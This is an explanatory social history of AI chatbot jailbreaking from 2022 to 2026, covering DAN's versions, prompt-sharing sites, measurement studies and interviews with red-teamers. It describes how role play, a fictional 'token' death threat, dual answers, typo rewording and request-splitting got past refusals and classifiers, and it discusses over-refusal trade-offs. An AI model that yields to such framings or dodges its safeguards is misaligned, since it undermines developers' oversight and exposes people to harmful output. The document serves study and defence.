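# How Jailbreaking AI Chatbots Went from Forum Prompts to Industry Research: A Social History

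## What a jailbreak is and where the practice came from

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should block. The model is usually a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The prompt is usually ordinary prose, such as a story to continue, a character to play or an odd set of rules for the reply. People began posting such prompts on Reddit and Twitter as soon as ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within four years jailbreaking had spread to academic papers, paid competitions and security companies, and in June 2026 a single jailbreak led the US government to act against a leading AI developer. The order of these events is easier to establish than how far the hobbyists caused them.

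### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a vast quantity of writing, much of it from the web. The model learns to continue almost any passage plausibly, including passages nobody would want. The developer then adds layers of safeguards that make it refuse some requests.

Refusal training changes the model itself, using ratings from people or other models to teach it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the older form taught the model either to comply in full or to apologise and stop, depending on how harmful the request looked. That can work well for obviously harmful requests but badly for questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. When OpenAI asked its o3 model a detailed question about igniting fireworks, o3 treated it as innocent and supplied the numbers.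 GPT-5, released in August 2025, was trained with penalties for unsafe answers, scaled to their severity, and rewards for helpful safe ones. It withheld the numbers and offered a checklist of things to ask suppliers. Newer chatbots therefore often refuse only part of a request, which makes it less clear than it was in 2022 when someone has got past a refusal.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why ordinary language can defeat this training. The first is "competing objectives". The model is also trained to follow instructions and to continue text naturally, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict with refusing. If a user gets the model to open its reply in a cooperative tone, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so the model tends to carry on. When the researchers replaced the cooperative opening with a bare greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving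 the harmful answers. The second reason is "mismatched generalization". A model learns many skills from its original training, including obscure codes and minor languages, but safety training covers far fewer situations. The model may therefore understand a request in a form that safety training missed and still not refuse it.

Attacks built on these two ideas drew on-topic answers to all 32 harmful requests that the researchers took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still sorts manual jailbreaks into the same two categories.

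A company that builds a product on a model adds another layer, the system prompt. These written instructions come before the user's message and might, for example, tell the model to act as a concise financial assistant. This layer has a more basic weakness, because the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one run of text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight, but they cannot stop the rest of the text from influencing its output.

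A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its first generation of classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. This attack success rate is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful, so it depends on the judge and the attempts chosen. The attackers who still got through had split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or had the model disguise its answer with harmless words. A classifier that checks only the answer cannot detect what those words stand for. Anthropic's second version checks the question and answer together, and attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in it during more than 1,700 hours of the company's own testing.

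Setting every layer to its strictest would stop more attacks, but it would also make the model less useful to ordinary users by refusing more harmless questions. The first classifiers made Claude refuse slightly more of these questions and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

### Jailbreaks, red teaming, prompt injection and misuse

Definitions of a jailbreak differ slightly. NIST defines it as an attack by the system's main user, intended to get around restrictions on the output. Wei and colleagues describe a modified prompt used in place of one the model would refuse. Both definitions require a safeguard to bypass, so someone who asks a chatbot for a hundred fake product reviews and gets them on the first attempt has misused it but not jailbroken it.

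Red teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find faults before others exploit them. The term comes from military war games, in which the red team plays the enemy. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23. Their paper, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, broadened the term to include unpaid enthusiasts, as long as they shared their results for the benefit of developers and the public.

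In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI application reads, turning the application against its user or developer. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term, argues in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that an attack is an injection only if the application has combined its developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. Jailbreaking targets the safety measures inside the model. The security company Pillar Security, however, notes that OWASP and MITRE, which publish catalogues of security threats, both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. This makes some sense because both attacks use crafted input, but they tend to have different victims. A jailbreaker is a user acting against the company's rules, while an injection often lets a stranger act against the user.

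The definition of a jailbreak has no threshold for harm. If a chatbot refuses to tell rude jokes and the user gets them by asking it to play a foul-mouthed comedian, that is a jailbreak, even though nobody is worse off. It would not be one if the chatbot had told the jokes on request. Some real cases are this mild. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, describes how Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Leaving harm out of the definition makes jailbreaks easier to count, but it also makes it harder to tell how much a particular one matters.

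When a tester under contract types the same words as someone jailbreaking a chatbot as a joke, the result is a jailbreak and also red teaming, because the developer asked for the attack and receives the findings. People without a contract had a less certain position, at least in 2023. According to Metz, OpenAI encouraged the public to push the limits of its models but reserved the right to warn, suspend or ban those who kept doing so.

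A web page with hidden instructions for any AI assistant reading it to forward the user's emails is an example of prompt injection, and the user has done nothing improper. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible instructions for the recruiter's software to approve it. Riedl tried something milder on his own web page, where he used white text on a white background to list Roko's Basilisk, the malevolent AI of a well-known thought experiment, among his friends. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chat repeated the claim. He had planted a false fact rather than a command, but it reached the chatbot the same way, through hidden text. The categories can also combine, since hidden text may contain a jailbreak.

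### From Unix jails to iPhones

On Unix computers, administrators built jails with the chroot command, which confines a program to one branch of the file system so that whoever controls the program cannot see the rest of the machine. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick describes how he and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories dealt with an intruder who tried to obtain the password file from their internet gateway in January 1991. Cheswick sent him a password file, and the group led him on for several months, using a chroot "Jail" to watch what he did. In a NetBSD mailing list discussion of the phrase "chroot jail", Bellovin (2001) traced it to that paper, which he dated to January 1992.

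The word "jailbreak" may have come from breaking out of such a jail, though this is more a plausible guess than a documented origin. The popular sense came with the iPhone, from 2007 onwards. Owners jailbroke their phones to escape Apple's restrictions, then changed the background image or installed unapproved software, some of it pirated. Chatbot users borrowed the word from them, though it fits imperfectly. Jailbreaking an iPhone alters the device until an update undoes the change, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot changes nothing on the company's servers. The user has to enter the prompt again in every new conversation, and it may stop working whenever the company adjusts the model.

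In Metz's article, Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, placed jailbreakers in a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools, which goes back at least to the phone phreaking of the 1950s. Phreaks reproduced the tones that controlled the telephone network to make free calls. Burrell saw chatbot jailbreaking as mostly "playful hacker behavior" but cautioned that people could use it in less playful ways. She was comparing the people, but the techniques are also similar. The old telephone network took its commands over the same line that carried speech, much as a language model takes its instructions in the same text as everything else. However, phreaks had to understand the telephone system, whereas jailbreakers, as Inie and colleagues observe, can work in natural language alone.

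### Before ChatGPT

Users were finding gaps in the filters on language models well before November 2022. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, launched in December 2019 on a model from OpenAI and let players type whatever they liked. Some soon found that the model wrote sexual scenes fluently. Latitude added an optional "safe mode", which removed suggestions containing certain words. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some players noticed that safe mode improved the erotica, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. The filter blocked specific words but not other ways of expressing the same meaning, a weakness that later jailbreakers deliberately exploited.

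In the spring of 2021, OpenAI found that some players were using AI Dungeon to generate sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act. Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling its players, Utah Business reported. The filter misfired on innocent phrases (one complaint concerned an "8-year-old laptop"), and moderators started reading private stories. AI Dungeon's later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, acknowledges that some players lost their accounts over text the model had written. In August, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude settled on a compromise in which input that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead.

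The AI Dungeon episode is a suggestive but loose precedent for jailbreaking. Before April 2021 there was little filtering to get around, and much of what players did was plain misuse or ordinary adult fiction. For the period afterwards, Wired and Latitude document anger and wrongful bans much better than they document anyone beating the filter. The stronger link is that AI Dungeon already had Reddit and Discord communities where users compared notes on a model's restrictions and resented them.

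The other forerunner is better documented. On 12 September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed on Twitter that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an order to do something else. This worked even after he added a warning that the text might be designed to trick the model. The same day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in the same month. Three days after Goodside's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten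 to overthrow the president.

Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing language models. Four days after the attack was named, he had written in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

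All of this took place in tweets and blog posts. Most of the early evidence about jailbreaking is what researchers call grey literature, which circulates outside journals in forum posts, code repositories and company reports. ChatGPT then greatly increased the number of people producing it. GPT-3 had reached the public mainly through other companies' products, whereas anyone could type to ChatGPT directly. ChatGPT also refused requests in full sentences, and together these made its limits easy to find and tempting to test.

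### Timeline, November 2022 to late 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and users begin sharing screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit.
- Winter 2022–23: Reddit users circulate DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt.
- Early 2023: Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, opens Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors submit jailbreak prompts and vote on them.
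- Spring 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 with stronger restrictions. Its president, Greg Brockman, says that the company is considering a bounty programme, which would pay outsiders for reporting faults.
- July 2023: Wei and colleagues publish their explanation of why safety training fails. In the same month Andy Zou and colleagues publish an automated attack that carries over from one model to others.
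- March 2024: Willison sets out his distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection.
- February 2025: Anthropic publishes the first paper on its classifiers, which Willison (2025) noted on 3 February. A bounty programme for breaking them turns up one universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests.
- March 2025: NIST publishes official definitions of jailbreak, prompt injection and red teaming.
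- August 2025: OpenAI replaces all-or-nothing refusal training in GPT-5.
- January 2026: Anthropic announces its second generation of classifiers and reports no universal jailbreak against them so far.
- June 2026: The US Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 among them, after a jailbreak that the company, as Willison (2026) reports, classed as "narrow, non-universal". Anthropic restores the models on 1 July.
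- October 2026: Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice.

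## Forum prompts: how DAN was written, shared and patched

A college student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider wrote DAN, the best-known early jailbreak. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) gives only his first name, Walker, and his age, 22. He began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. On r/ChatGPT, Reddit's main forum for the chatbot, people were already getting it to imitate a computer terminal or to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". Others were building deliberately evil versions, but Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he wanted a neutral one that would ignore the preset restrictions. After about an hour and a half of testing, he had a prompt that told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of the rules that bound other AIs.

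He posted it in mid-December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend", and it rose to the top of the forum. Speaking as DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for Kennedy's assassination and gave the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control. It also explained the most painful order in which to pull out someone's teeth. Most of this was silly, some was nasty, and very little was of practical use.

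Sources disagree slightly about who came first. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another Reddit user, Seabout, with the first instructional guide, posted on 15 December. The Post and Getahun both credit Walker, and Kotaku printed a screenshot of his in which DAN gives the date as 14 December. That date is imperfect evidence, since the prompt encouraged DAN to state things without checking them. Still, Walker is the likelier author, as both newsrooms interviewed him and neither mentions a rival.

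### Versions and patches

Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, including some about covid-19, and reminders to stay in character did not help. So users rewrote the prompt and numbered each new version like software. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0, by a user called AfSchool, to 16 December. Version 2.5's author had noticed that particular words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", tended to make ChatGPT drop the role. Version 3.0, which David Blunk told Getahun he had written, followed on 9 January 2023. The tone became more commanding with each rewrite. Walker told the Post that at one point asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough.

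On 4 February a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game. In the game, ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost four whenever it failed to answer as DAN, and would cease to exist if it ran out. This version spread well beyond Reddit, and one Twitter post about it drew almost 7,300 likes in a day.

No one controlled the numbering. Anyone could copy the latest text, change it and claim the next number, and there was some prestige in doing so. SessionGloomy told Getahun that he had partly wanted to see how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. In *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he told Pero that another of his versions, DAN Heavy, was a way to "join the leagues" of DAN creators.

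Users assumed that OpenAI was reading their posts and fixing the loopholes. By 6 February some on r/ChatGPT wondered whether the company had trained the model to resist the name DAN itself. OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with the Post, although its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, estimated that fixes arrived about every two weeks before GPT-4. He was speaking in April 2023 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. A single failed prompt was weak evidence of a patch, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. But so many people reported failures in the same weeks that deliberate patching seems likely, even if nobody outside OpenAI could tell which changes were aimed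 at DAN.

### Why a character worked, and what the tokens added

Vice called role play the key to getting past ChatGPT's filters. Refusal training had taught the model how ChatGPT should respond to a forbidden question. The DAN prompt instead set a scene with a character who never refuses, which made a refusal an unlikely next line. This is a clear case of what Wei and colleagues later called competing objectives.

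Several versions also asked for two answers to every question, one from ChatGPT and one from DAN. When Walker asked for the time, ChatGPT said it could not know, while DAN gave it to the minute. The double format probably helped because the model could give its usual refusal in the first answer and then had to make the second one different.

The tokens in DAN 5.0 were points in a game, unrelated to the tokens that a language model processes. The penalty was an empty threat, since users could not shut ChatGPT down. SessionGloomy wrote that it seemed to scare the model into submission, but Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model was only predicting likely words. In the stories and conversations it learned from, people threatened with death often give in, so compliance was a plausible continuation.

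It is unclear how much the token game helped. Users posted many examples of DAN 5.0 working, but the accounts from that winter include no test of the same prompt without the game. Prompt writers may have been making their prompts more complicated than necessary. Albert, whose own jailbreaks could be very elaborate, told the podcast he was surprised that a short scene in which a villain starts to explain his plan worked on GPT-4 for many kinds of request.

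### Where people traded prompts

On r/ChatGPT, prompts competed for votes with everything else people posted about the chatbot. Readers voted for whatever they enjoyed, so a funny screenshot could do as well as a reliable prompt. The comments were a better guide to which prompts worked. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of in-the-wild prompts, observed that discussion under these posts often focused on whether the prompt worked. r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a more specialised forum that Reddit banned in 2025, gained 12,800 members in its first six months.

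Discord is a chat platform divided into servers, which people join through invitation links. Some ChatGPT servers had channels for collecting prompts, where members could test and revise them together. Good prompts became known through conversation, and people outside the server could not easily find them.

Good prompts were scattered among long blocks of text in old threads. Albert, who later went to work for Anthropic, wanted them in one place and hoped people would improve them faster if they were all looking at the same list. He gathered jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums, added his own and put them on Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could copy a prompt with a click or share a short link to it. He had planned a separate section for each chatbot but dropped the idea when he found that the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes.

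The site sorted prompts in three ways. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that new submissions went through a brief vetting process. Logged-in users then voted each prompt up or down, and the page ranked them by upvotes minus downvotes. Albert also gave prompts a "jailbreak score". He ran each one against about 50 questions, from asking for a swear word to asking for help killing people, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer was offensive. This small benchmark, built by a student for a hobby site, had the same weakness as many later ones, in that it did not check whether an offensive answer was also correct or useful.

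Vote totals built up over months would tend to favour older prompts, including any that had stopped working, unless users came back to change their votes. The list was also short for such a well-known site. In 188 archived snapshots from 2023, Piet and colleagues found 76 distinct prompts that met their criteria. Shen and colleagues counted 79 prompts in all and report that the site stopped updating after May 2023.

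FlowGPT was more of a marketplace than Jailbreak Chat, which ranked prompts by whether voters thought they worked. Its founders were Jay Dang, a Berkeley computer science dropout, and Lifan Wang, a former engineering manager at Amazon. The Express Tribune describes a feed that recommended apps from trending categories, with a thumbs-up button, a usage count for each app and a way to tip creators. FlowGPT had commercial reasons to promote whatever people kept using, and jailbreaks were one tag among many. SiliconANGLE's *AI app startup FlowGPT raises $10M in funding* (2024) reported that the company raised the money from investors in February 2024.

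### A year of prompts in one dataset

Shen and colleagues tried to measure the sharing of jailbreak prompts. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks.

That number depends largely on how users labelled their own posts. A prompt counted as a jailbreak if it was tagged "jailbreak" on FlowGPT or posted in r/ChatGPTJailbreak. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts, half of which had been counted as jailbreaks, and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

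Piet and colleagues were less satisfied with the data when they reused it to train a jailbreak detector, because they wanted only universal jailbreaks. Only about a third of the 2,674 dated entries qualified. (That count is higher than the original 1,405, apparently because they kept reposted copies.) They threw out 1,036 entries from FlowGPT alone, mostly long role-play stories written to produce explicit content in one particular scenario. Such stories can still be jailbreaks in the ordinary sense, and the figure of 1,405 includes them alongside universal prompts like DAN.

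The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, and 632 of these (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific, on Discord, refined and posted 36 prompts across three servers over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out.

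The number of accounts may not match the number of people, because one person may have several. The count also leaves out people who only tested prompts or suggested changes in the comments, and Jailbreak Chat supplied no account data. Even so, the pattern fits the history of DAN, in which many people contributed once and a few kept revising.

The 131 "jailbreak communities" reported in the paper are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. The researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find densely linked clusters. Copies of the same prompt would therefore be in the same "community" even if the people who posted them were strangers.

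About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. One of these, which the researchers called "Basic", held the original DAN and its close relatives, and gained no new prompts after October 2023. Another, "Advanced", had prompts more than twice as long as those in "Basic". They combined several tricks, including the pretence that ChatGPT had a hidden mode for developers.

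Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The true delay may have been longer for some. The dataset seems to have missed Walker's original DAN prompt, because the jailbreaks collected from r/ChatGPT only begin in February 2023. The earliest DAN prompt it contains dates from 8 January, more than three weeks after his post.

Some Discord users deliberately slowed the spread of prompts to other platforms. Prompts in a cluster called "Anarchy" took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the surrounding comments, the researchers found people asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might attract attention. This is good evidence that some users believed OpenAI was watching, though it comes mainly from one cluster.

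Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of new jailbreaks each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and FlowGPT was the main one still growing. Shen and colleagues concluded that users had begun packaging a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service.

This is probably true in part, but the migration looks larger in the data than it was. The researchers had chosen their six Discord servers in advance, and three of those servers yielded no prompts after September, so anyone who moved to a newer or more private server would have been missed. The content was also changing. Two of the latest large clusters, "Exception" and "Narrative", existed only on FlowGPT, a site built for characters, and the prompt that best represents "Exception" sets up a sexually explicit role-play. Some of the apparent migration of jailbreakers was therefore growth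 in erotic fiction on that site.

### Testing the prompts on six models

Shen and colleagues then tested how well the prompts worked. They took five from each of the 11 largest clusters, 55 in all, and combined them with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They had generated the questions with GPT-4 and reviewed them. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They used another language model, ChatGLM, to judge whether each reply answered the question, and its judgments matched human labels about 90% of the time.

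| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Five of the most effective prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Users had mostly written them for ChatGPT, but they also worked on models from other companies.

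The first column needs some care, though, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak. It did so because OpenAI's policy also covered topics such as legal opinions, financial advice and campaign material. On political lobbying, it answered 97% of questions unaided, and jailbreaks lowered this to 90%. When playing one persona designed for sexual role-play, the model declined to write campaign emails because they were not the persona's purpose. Jailbreaks made a much bigger difference where the model had been refusing. For illegal activity, they raised the success rate from 5% to 52% on average, and the best prompt reached 100%.

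The tests also showed that wide circulation was a weak guide to how well a prompt worked. The researchers tried 129 prompts from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5, and these had an average success rate of 64.4%, only slightly below the 68.5% for the famous ones. Sixteen of them succeeded more than 95% of the time but had gone almost unnoticed.

Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts, and they tended to get longer as the year went on. But the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant, which fits Albert's suspicion that some parts of the prompts were unnecessary.

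Adding a separate filter did little to help. OpenAI's moderation tool, the best of the three that the researchers tested, lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by 9.1 percentage points and the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43.1 points. The other two filters cut the average by three points or less.

### The November 2023 patch

Shen and colleagues had started with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The June version was almost as easy to jailbreak, with an average success rate of 67.1%, but the average fell to 10.3% for the version of 6 November. Against that version, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time, and the most effective one worked 47.7% of the time. The success rate of the less widely shared prompts also fell, from 61.4% to 16.2%, although three still worked more than 80% of the time.

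This is the clearest evidence from the period that OpenAI had acted against the forums' prompts, because the researchers could run the same texts on dated versions of one model. When they combined the failed jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the new version still refused, but it answered the forbidden questions without a jailbreak about as often as before. OpenAI seemed to have trained the model, or some undisclosed filter around it, to recognise the jailbreak text rather than the harmful request, though the company did not confirm this.

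Rewording the prompts weakened this defence, as expected of one that recognises particular texts. The researchers translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or added random typos. Adding typos to 10% of the best prompt's words raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average prompt recovered less. With the most effective method, its success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, regaining about half of what it had lost in the update. Beating a prompt's previous score usually took fewer than ten rewrites.

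DAN's writers had done much the same by hand the previous winter, when they removed the words that made ChatGPT drop the role and posted the result under a new number. The researchers' version was quicker and didn't require understanding why the old wording had failed. Patching still made a difference, because someone who copied an old prompt from a website in late 2023 would usually have got a refusal and needed to do some work to get further.

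### After 2023

People continued to use DAN for entertainment. In March 2024, according to Know Your Meme, videos of people chatting and flirting with a DAN persona in ChatGPT's voice mode spread on TikTok.

People also continued to trade new jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. This suggests that Discord and Reddit had not faded, although the 2023 figures implied they had. The question remains open because the researchers did not monitor FlowGPT.

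Gasmi and colleagues put each prompt through 71 kinds of rewriting and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% got partial or ambiguous answers. The 2.0% isn't directly comparable with the 68.5% from early 2023, because the two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues tested prompts as users had written them and counted any real answer as a success, even if the question was fairly harmless. Gasmi and colleagues counted every rewritten version as a separate attempt, and some of the rewriting, such as converting the text into code, may well have ruined prompts that worked in their original form.

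## Who the jailbreakers are and why they do it

The prompt collections of 2023 contain usernames and prompts but very little about the people behind them. The best evidence about those people comes from a survey of ordinary chatbot users and long interviews with enthusiasts.

### Ordinary users

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed chatbot users in Britain in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. From 3,270 adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, they selected those who used a chatbot at least once a week and got 906 usable responses. Because many people jailbreak without knowing the word, they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to get the output anyway.

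In the survey, 231 people said they had tried jailbreaking a chatbot. That is about a quarter of the full sample, though the researchers report it as 28%, apparently leaving out people who skipped the question. Roughly two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal had tried to get past it.

These figures include failed attempts, and the question was broad. One respondent was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another was sure that the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Rewording a question after a mistaken refusal is very different from writing DAN, so the survey probably overstates how many people the regulars of r/ChatGPTJailbreak would have recognised as jailbreakers. But it suggests that people who meet a refusal normally keep trying. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of this behaviour.

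Respondents gave three motives about equally often: 129 were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120, about half of all respondents, wanted specific information. Some gave more than one reason.

About 32% of the men in the sample had tried jailbreaking, compared with 16% of the women. Age made no clear difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots did it more often, but a statistical model combining these characteristics could not predict who jailbroke. The gender gap is therefore fairly reliable as a description, but the reason for it is unknown.

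### The enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues, whose study appeared in PLOS One in January 2025, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when DAN was only a few weeks old. They first approached the people who were most active in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. By the time they stopped, new interviews were adding little.

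The group included an artist, a game designer, several research scientists, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. At least eight had doctorates. Willison and Goodside, who had publicised prompt injection that September, are among the participants thanked by name.

Of the 28 interviewees, 24 were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to be interviewed. The researchers suggest that tinkering with technology may appeal less to women, but leave the question to future research. In the British survey, women made up 26% of those who had tried jailbreaking, so most jailbreakers do seem to be men, though perhaps by a smaller margin than in the interviews.

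Snowball sampling tends to lead from one person to others like them. Recruitment also centred on Twitter, Slack and Discord, whereas DAN's writers gathered on Reddit. This approach could easily have missed people who traded prompts privately, who wrote in languages other than English, or who wanted erotica and didn't want to discuss it with researchers on a video call. Criminals had obvious reasons not to take part. Nationality is another gap, because the study lists the interviewees' jobs and employers but not their nationalities, and Grosse and Ebert surveyed only one country.

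Inie and colleagues used the interviews to develop a grounded theory, which is an explanation built from what people tell the researchers rather than from a starting hypothesis. The method suits activities that nobody has properly defined yet. They recorded almost 27 hours of video, attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, and sorted the tags into 16 categories. They then worked out how the categories were related to explain what draws people to the activity, how they go about it and what happens as a result.

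This method can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, so the researchers mostly avoided giving numbers. They also invited one of the interviewees to help with the analysis, and the acknowledgements list Stray, the paper's second author, among the participants. This probably helped the team understand the community better but made them less detached from it.

### What the interviewees wanted

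Most of the jailbreakers attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by a passing thought. Another tried to get a model to write a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, and was delighted when it had them hug instead.

Others were worried. One interviewee wanted to show Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and everyone else that Altman did not have his models under control. Several thought the press was paying attention to the wrong failures. They argued that it hardly matters if a chatbot is rude to the one person who spent twenty messages provoking it. They were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks that reach other people through an application.

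Jailbreaking also offered attention and the prospect of paid work. One participant's joke prompt had reached 100,000 people on Twitter. Some participants were already professional testers or security researchers, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

One interviewee estimated that the community at this point had no more than a dozen active people on Twitter, plus the group chats around them. Even so, a member of a corporate red team told the researchers that academic methods had worked for a first exercise, but that for the next systems the team started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months. This is early and direct evidence that hobbyists influenced industry practice, although it comes from a single anonymous interview.

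### A definition and the people it fits badly

The interviewees had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking, while others preferred alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" (an LLM is a large language model) and gave it five characteristics:

- It is limit-seeking, meaning that people try to make a model do what its creators did not want.
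- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, because people write the prompts themselves instead of generating them automatically.
- It is a team effort, even among strangers, because they constantly borrow and improve one another's ideas.
- It requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why the result works.

The researchers also sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which fall into five families. One family changes the form of the language, for example by using computer code or a very formal style. Another relies on the kinds of persuasion people use on each other. A third sets up an imaginary world with different rules, and a fourth uses a fictional genre or character, as DAN did. The last exploits features of the model itself, such as the randomness of its answers. A typical attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

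Non-malice is the weakest part of the definition. The researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also chose to study people who shared their jailbreaks openly, which excludes most of those with something to hide. The definition fits this community well enough, but it isn't much evidence of the intentions of jailbreakers in general.

It also doesn't quite fit people who jailbreak for erotica. The people who wrote sexual role-plays on FlowGPT worked by hand, shared their prompts and mostly meant no harm. But they saw refusals as a nuisance and would have had no reason to jailbreak the chatbot if it had written the scene on request, whereas a limit-seeker would have looked for another limit. The same is largely true of the survey respondents who only wanted information.

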